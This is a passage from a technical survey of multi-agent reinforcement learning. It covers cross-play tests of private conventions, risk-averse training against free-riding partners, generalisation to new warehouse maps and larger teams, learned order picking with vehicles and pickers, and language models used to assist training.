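If a larger entropy bonus raises both entropy and deliveries, settling on a policy too early becomes a much more likely explanation for the failure. If entropy rises but deliveries stay near zero, a lack of variety in the agents' actions can't be the only cause, and the researcher can test the number of requests next.

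## Testing new partners, unseen layouts and realistic order picking

Most of the learned teams so far were tested with their training partners on their training map. A high score therefore shows that the team found a way to work together, but not whether each agent could cope with a new partner, a larger team or a different building. A company that replaces its robots one at a time or rearranges its shelves would need to know that.

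### Private conventions

*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a card game. Two players have to pick the same card out of five without communicating. A pair that trains together may settle on always picking green and win every game, while another pair does the same with purple. If a player from the first pair then plays with one from the second, they lose every game. If each pair settles on a card at random, players from different pairs match 20% of the time.

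Agents can form similar conventions in all three environments. In speaker-listener, for example, if two runs settle on their codes at random, a speaker from one and a listener from the other agree on one colour in three, on average. The listener then does no better than if it guessed, and worse than if it ignored the speaker and stood in the middle.

In cooperative-only LBF, one pair of agents may always start with the leftmost item and another with the rightmost. In RWARE, one team may drive down the outer aisles and up the centre, while another does the reverse. If robots from the two teams shared a warehouse, they would meet head-on in aisles one cell wide.

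Ordinary training gives agents no reason to avoid such conventions, because any rule works as long as both partners follow it.

### Cross-play

The usual test for private conventions is cross-play, in which agents from separate training runs play together without learning any further. Let $J(\pi_1^A, \pi_2^B)$ be the return when the first agent comes from run $A$ and the second from run $B$. The cross-play score of the two runs is

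$$J_{XP}(A,B) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[J(\pi_1^A, \pi_2^B) + J(\pi_1^B, \pi_2^A)\right].$$

The formula averages over both arrangements because the two agents in a team may have learned different jobs.

With ten runs, a researcher can fill in a 10x10 table, with the ordinary scores in the ten diagonal cells and the results for mixed teams in the other 90. Those 90 results are not independent, because each run contributes to 18 of them, so the sample size is still ten.

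A low cross-play score can come from incompatible private conventions or from weak agents. If the team from run $B$ scores badly even by itself, its agents may be weak partners. Private conventions are a more likely cause when both teams score well separately but badly together.

Other-play is a training method that discourages these conventions by showing each agent its own randomly relabelled version of the task in each episode. Benintendi and colleagues applied it to LBF by mirroring the grid independently for each agent. The rule "go to the leftmost item" then often sends the two agents to different places, so training no longer reinforces it.

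Other-play removes bad conventions but may not replace them. In the card game, the players still match only 20% of the time. Benintendi and colleagues therefore let each agent see where in the scene its partner's network had just attended, and trained it to attend to the objects its partner would attend to next. They tested this on a fully visible 12x12 LBF grid with two agents, eight items that needed both agents, and 50 steps. Their method had the highest cross-play score of those they compared.

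However, those agents have an advantage because they are told what their partner is attending to, which standard LBF doesn't do. The partner also needs a network that produces this information, so the method wouldn't help with a scripted or human partner.

### Training with an awkward partner

Teams can also depend too much on one member. Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, studied free-riding, where one agent leaves the work to its partner. They trained pairs with IPPO in a small kitchen game that rewarded both agents for delivering onions but penalized each agent for its own movements. In all 30 runs, one agent learned to stand still while the other did the work. When agents from different runs were paired, two idle agents achieved little, but a worker did well with almost any partner, so the cross-play results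 form a checkerboard pattern.

Their solution is strategic risk aversion, which makes an agent prepare for a partner that behaves somewhat worse than expected. If agent $i$ follows strategy $x_i$ and its partner follows $x_{-i}$, the agent maximises

$$\min_{p}\left[U_i(x_i, p) + \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}(p, x_{-i})\right],$$

where $U_i$ is its expected payoff and $p$ is a hypothetical way for the partner to behave. The KL term measures how far $p$ departs from the partner's real behaviour. When $\tau$ is close to zero, the agent plans for the partner it actually has. As $\tau$ grows, it plans for worse ones.

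A simple game from the paper shows the effect. Both players receive 1 if at least one of them works, and working costs 0.4. Suppose that the partner works 90% of the time. An ordinary agent expects 0.9 from idling and 0.6 from working, so it idles. With $\tau = 10$, the formula values idling at only

$$-\tfrac{1}{10}\ln\left(0.9\,e^{-10} + 0.1\right) \approx 0.23,$$

while working still gives 0.6, so the agent works. (This leaves out a bonus for varied actions that the full method also uses.)

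Qu and colleagues prove that in a class of two-player games like this one, enough risk aversion rules out any given amount of free-riding. Preventing free-riding can lower the total payoff, which is 1.6 here if only one player works but 1.2 if both do.

In larger tasks, the worst partner is too hard to calculate, so the method trains an extra network, the adversary, to act as one. During training, the adversary takes the partner's place and learns to lower the agent's return, but it is penalized for departing from what the real partner currently does. The penalty keeps it from learning extreme sabotage that no real partner would attempt. The resulting algorithm, SRPO, is otherwise the same as IPPO.

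For the warehouse test, Qu and colleagues trained both methods on tiny-4ag-easy, which has four robots and eight requests. They ran each method ten times for 20 million steps, and the robots received a small bonus for picking up a requested shelf. All the robots shared one policy, and in SRPO the adversary took control of one robot at random. The researchers then put up to ten robots on the same map without retraining them. In the cross-play test, half the robots used the policy from one run and half used the policy from another.

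With four robots, SRPO performed about as well as IPPO. As the team grew, IPPO's deliveries dropped quickly, which Qu and colleagues attribute to more frequent collisions. With ten robots, SRPO delivered substantially more than IPPO, whether they all used one policy or the team was mixed. The paper graphs the delivery rates but doesn't include a table of values.

It does give exact figures for a different test, in which two language models debated maths problems and both had to reach the right answer. SRPO beat IPPO for all six pairs of models, by 1.7 to 13.8 percentage points. The largest gain was from 71.0% to 84.8%. However, the researchers trained each model only once with each method.

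A more likely explanation for the warehouse result than free-riding is that the adversary got in the way and the other robots learned to work around it. Free-riding is unlikely because the robots shared a single policy and had no penalty for moving, so no robot had a role that let it leave the work to the others. Working around a robot that is in the way would matter more with ten robots on a small map. Counting blocked moves as the team grows would help test this explanation.

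In tag, Qu and colleagues tested two predators with unfamiliar partners and against a prey they had not trained against. IPPO's predators did well in training but much worse in both tests. SRPO's predators scored slightly lower in training, but their scores fell far less in the tests. This supports the earlier concern that predators trained against one fixed prey may learn only how that prey behaves.

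A simpler remedy is to give agents a larger bonus for varied actions, which makes them less likely to settle on arbitrary conventions. This has worked in the card game Hanabi, but Qu and colleagues found that it wasn't enough in tag or the kitchen game. SRPO takes roughly twice as long to train for the same number of steps, though sharing one adversary among all the robots avoids having to train one for each.

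### Unseen maps and larger teams

A held-out test changes the task instead of the partners. The change can be small. For example, *Multi-agent In-context Coordination via Decentralized Memory Retrieval* trains three LBF agents on a 9x9 grid with nine possible food positions, then tests them with food in other positions. Harder tests use new maps or larger teams.

*Learning Task Embeddings for Teamwork Adaptation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Schäfer, Storkey and colleagues, 2022) is an early study of agents that could keep learning after moving to a new map. Each agent also received a task embedding, a short list of numbers that a network computes from recent observations, actions and rewards to identify the current task. Teams that moved from tiny-4ag to small-4ag made 26.6 to 27.7 deliveries with embeddings and 28.5 without them, so the embeddings didn't help there. Teams that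 started from scratch on small-4ag made only 0.12, but they had trained for half as many steps in total.

Earlier training can also make robots perform worse. In a warehouse made of corridors, four robots trained from scratch made 50.1 deliveries, compared with 42.8 for robots that had first trained on tiny-4ag. Schäfer and colleagues suggest that the experienced robots explored less. Embeddings were more useful in a game where agents had to work together to push a box.

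*Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* allows no further learning on the new task. The researchers recorded episodes while Sable agents trained on several tasks, then trained a single network on all the recordings. The network received no task label, so it had to infer the kind of warehouse from its observations.

| | Training tasks | Held-out tasks |
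|---|---|---|
| RWARE | tiny with 2, 4 or 8 robots; small with 2 or 4; medium with 2 or 8; extra-large with 8 | tiny with 16; small, medium and extra-large with 16 or 32; large with 16; giant and colossal with 32; titanic with 16 or 32 |
| LBF | 8x8 grid with 2 agents; 10x10 with 3; 15x15 with 3 or 4; 16x16 with 5 | 12x12 grid with 4 agents; 14x14 with 3; 17x17 with 6 or 8 |

The RWARE test is much harder than the LBF test. Every held-out warehouse has at least twice as many robots as any training warehouse, and five of the 12 also use a new map. In LBF, two of the four held-out tasks have grid and team sizes within the training range.

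The scores below are averages over the held-out tasks, scaled so that 1 is the return of a Sable team trained directly on the task. All three methods use the same network. Behaviour cloning copies the recorded actions, while Oryx and conservative Q-learning also use the rewards to judge which actions were good.

| Method | RWARE | LBF |
|---|---|---|
| Oryx | 0.587 | 0.803 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 0.620 | 0.562 |
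| Behaviour cloning | 0.415 | 0.797 |

Averaged over the three methods, training on many tasks instead of one multiplied the held-out score by 5.4 in RWARE but by only 1.3 in LBF. The easier choice of held-out tasks may partly explain the difference. Schäfer and colleagues suggest another explanation, that LBF already varies so much between episodes that agents learn most of what they need from a single task.

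In RWARE, recording five times as many episodes of the same tasks improved scores on the training tasks but not on the held-out ones. Adding new tasks helped much more.

Larger networks also helped, especially in RWARE, where the researchers tried sizes from 116,000 to 13 million parameters. Scores on both training and held-out tasks rose consistently up to 6.2 million. An earlier study of Oryx on single tasks had found the smallest of these sizes to be best, so larger networks seem to become useful when they have more kinds of task to learn.

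The paper supports these findings with a theorem. If a policy's return changes smoothly from one task to another, its shortfall on a new task is at most

$$\varepsilon + 2L\,d,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is its largest shortfall on the training tasks, $d$ is the distance from the new task to the nearest training task, and $L$ measures how quickly returns change with distance. Larger networks can reduce $\varepsilon$, and more varied training tasks can reduce $d$. The assumption of smoothness could fail in a warehouse, where one extra robot might be enough to block an aisle.

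The trained network also behaved differently depending on the number of robots. With two robots on the medium map, both moved quickly through the aisles to search for shelves. With 32 robots on the same map, those that had finished their deliveries moved to the bottom right corner, out of the others' way. This is especially valuable in this version of RWARE because the episode ends when robots collide.

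A score of 0.62 is good for a team size the network had never seen, but it is measured relative to Sable, whose own result in a crowded warehouse may be far from the best possible. The agents also choose their actions in turn and share those choices as they work, so the experiments don't show whether robots that act only on their own observations would adapt as well.

### Order picking with vehicles and pickers

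A team that adapts to every RWARE map would still be doing a simplified version of warehouse work. In a real warehouse, an order consists of order lines, each giving a product and a quantity. Order picking means collecting those products and bringing them to one place. Success is usually measured by the pick rate, the number of order lines completed per hour.

Krnjaic, Steleac and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers*, studied two ways of organising order picking. In a person-to-goods warehouse, human pickers go to the shelves, and vehicles meet them to carry the products away. In a goods-to-person warehouse, which RWARE models in simplified form, machines bring the products to the people. Goods-to-person picking is faster but needs more investment and is harder to change.

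The researchers used a commercial simulator of person-to-goods warehouses from Dematic, a logistics automation company where most of them worked. For goods-to-person warehouses, they built TA-RWARE, the task-assignment version of RWARE. In TA-RWARE, a vehicle can't pick up a shelf by itself. A picking robot has to come to the same location to load the shelf onto the vehicle, and one is needed again when the vehicle returns the shelf. As in LBF, two agents have to meet, but the one that arrives first can wait for the other.

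Agents in both simulators choose a destination instead of a single step. A standard algorithm, A*, then finds the shortest path and moves the agent along it.

Choosing among all destinations is still difficult in a large warehouse, so Krnjaic and colleagues added a manager, a separate agent that learns together with the workers.

1. The manager looks at the state of the warehouse and assigns a zone, such as an aisle, to each worker that needs a new task.
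2. The worker chooses a location within its zone.
3. A* takes the worker to that location, and the worker is busy until it arrives.

In the largest simulated single-floor warehouse, this replaces a choice among 1,276 storage locations with a choice among 22 zones and then one among about 58 locations.

Fixed rules narrow the options further. A vehicle can only choose locations that hold something in its current order, which has five lines on average in that warehouse. A picker can only choose a location if a vehicle is heading there and no other picker is. These rules make learning easier, but they also prevent a picker from going early to wait where a vehicle will soon be needed.

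### Gains over hand-written rules

Krnjaic and colleagues compared their agents with three hand-written strategies. In Follow Me, several vehicles follow one picker on a short route through all their orders. Pickers are never idle but may walk a long way. In Pick, Don't Move, each picker stays in one zone and serves the vehicles that come there, which saves walking but can leave pickers in quiet zones idle. Dematic uses both in person-to-goods warehouses. The researchers wrote the third, Closest Task Assignment, for TA-RWARE. It gives each requested shelf to the nearest vehicle.

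They tested three learning methods, each with and without the manager. The table gives the pick rate of the best strategy or method of each kind. The first four rows come from Dematic's simulator.

| Warehouse | Vehicles and pickers | Hand-written | Learned, no manager | Learned, with manager | Gain from learning with a manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 2 aisles | 8 and 4 | 901 | 1,053 | 1,031 | 14% |
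| Medium, 10 aisles | 12 and 6 | 1,098 | 1,206 | 1,242 | 13% |
| Large, 22 aisles | 16 and 8 | 1,230 | 1,264 | 1,371 | 11% |
| Disjoint, two halves joined by a passage | 16 and 4 | 677 | 740 | 804 | 19% |
| TA-RWARE small | 8 and 4 | 52.7 | 65.2 | 66.7 | 27% |
| TA-RWARE large | 14 and 7 | 67.1 | 82.2 | 86.0 | 28% |

The last column compares the manager-based agents with the best hand-written strategy. Even the weakest of the three manager-based methods beat that strategy in every warehouse, so the gains don't depend on picking the best of the three.

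In TA-RWARE, agents without a manager already beat the hand-written strategy by 23% to 24%, which is most of the total gain. Adding a manager made the best result slightly worse in the small Dematic warehouse, but improved on the best result without one by about 9% in the large and disjoint warehouses.

The manager also helped workers that shared a network. In the large TA-RWARE warehouse, workers of the same type with identical policies reached 72.1 without a manager, partly because they kept getting in each other's way. They reached 85.0 when a manager sent them to different zones.

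These results are simulated, and the agents trained separately for 10,000 episodes in each warehouse. The results show that learning can find a good strategy for a particular building, but not that a trained team could move to another building, where a hand-written strategy could start work immediately.

### What choosing destinations changes

The delivery in the earlier RWARE example took 31 steps, including the return of the shelf. When each action is a destination, a vehicle makes only three choices: a shelf, a delivery point and an empty slot. Random choices are then far more likely to lead to a reward, and the learning algorithm has to trace that reward back through only a few decisions.

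Independent learners beat hand-written strategies in every warehouse under these conditions, whereas several standard methods hardly ever deliver a shelf in RWARE. This contrast suggests that the main difficulty in RWARE is finding and carrying out a long sequence of small movements. Dividing the work among the robots matters only after they have learned to deliver. The contrast also supports the earlier suggestion that a method that fails in RWARE might do much better in a warehouse that has its own planner.

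The comparison isn't a clean test of this explanation, because TA-RWARE also lets vehicles see the status of every shelf, hides useless destinations, and gives pickers a small reward for each load. To isolate the effect of destinations, a researcher could add them to ordinary RWARE while keeping the 3x3 view and the original reward.

Route planning also removes some of the coordination problem. Robots in RWARE must learn how to pass each other, while agents in TA-RWARE mostly learn who should meet whom and where.

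### Language models as helpers and players

Recent experiments in these environments mostly use language models to help train agents that then act without them. In *YOLO-MARL* (2024), a language model writes planning functions once, before training begins. After two million training steps in LBF, QMIX's return was 0.95 with these functions and 0.36 without them, while MADDPG's was 0.47 with them and 0.29 without. MAPPO reached 0.99 either way but learned faster with the functions, with a return of 0.94 after 200,000 steps instead of 0.38.

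Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used a small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, to adjust QMIX's reward. They wrote five measures of useful behaviour for each environment, such as how close the agents are to food. The model read an instruction in plain English and gave each measure a weight between 0 and 5. The agents received extra reward when the weighted total rose and lost reward when it fell.

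| Reward for QMIX | Success in spread | Success in LBF |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.4% | 0.1% |
| Extra reward, weights change gradually | 86.7% | 95.9% |
| Extra reward, weights change abruptly | 15.2% | – |

QMIX learns from up to 5,000 stored episodes. If the weights change abruptly, the rewards in older episodes no longer match the current ones, so the agents learn from contradictory information. Smoothing the changes prevented the collapse in the spread task.

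The LBF gain is large, but the language model may contribute little to it. Keddouri and colleagues found that any form of the extra reward made the task learnable, and they had written the measures themselves. A run with fixed, hand-chosen weights would show what the model adds.

Other researchers use language models in different parts of training. In *LERO* (2025), a language model writes reward functions and extra observations for spread. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one to guide communication between LBF agents that see only the adjacent cells. Its larger task has six agents on an 11x11 grid and sets each item's level to the sum of the three lowest agent levels, so any three agents can lift any item. This avoids the usual limit of four agents for cooperative-only food.

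Tests in which language models choose the actions themselves tend to use other environments. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) evaluates 13 models in ALEM, a longer game in which agents explore, craft objects and send each other messages. *NestRL* (2026) includes a language model as a teammate in the cooking game Overcooked. When the model chose individual movements, it often failed at jobs that needed only one agent, so the researchers gave it higher-level actions such as picking up an ingredient or delivering a plate. Stronger models have appeared since then. Krnjaic and colleagues made much the same change to the actions of warehouse robots.

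In warehouses, a language model can also improve the planner instead of controlling the robots. In *Late Autumn*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents adapt a general planner, which assigns tasks and finds paths, to a single floor modelled on an existing automated warehouse. Over six series of experiments, the agents increased the number of deliveries by changing the planner's code in patches that engineers can review before using.
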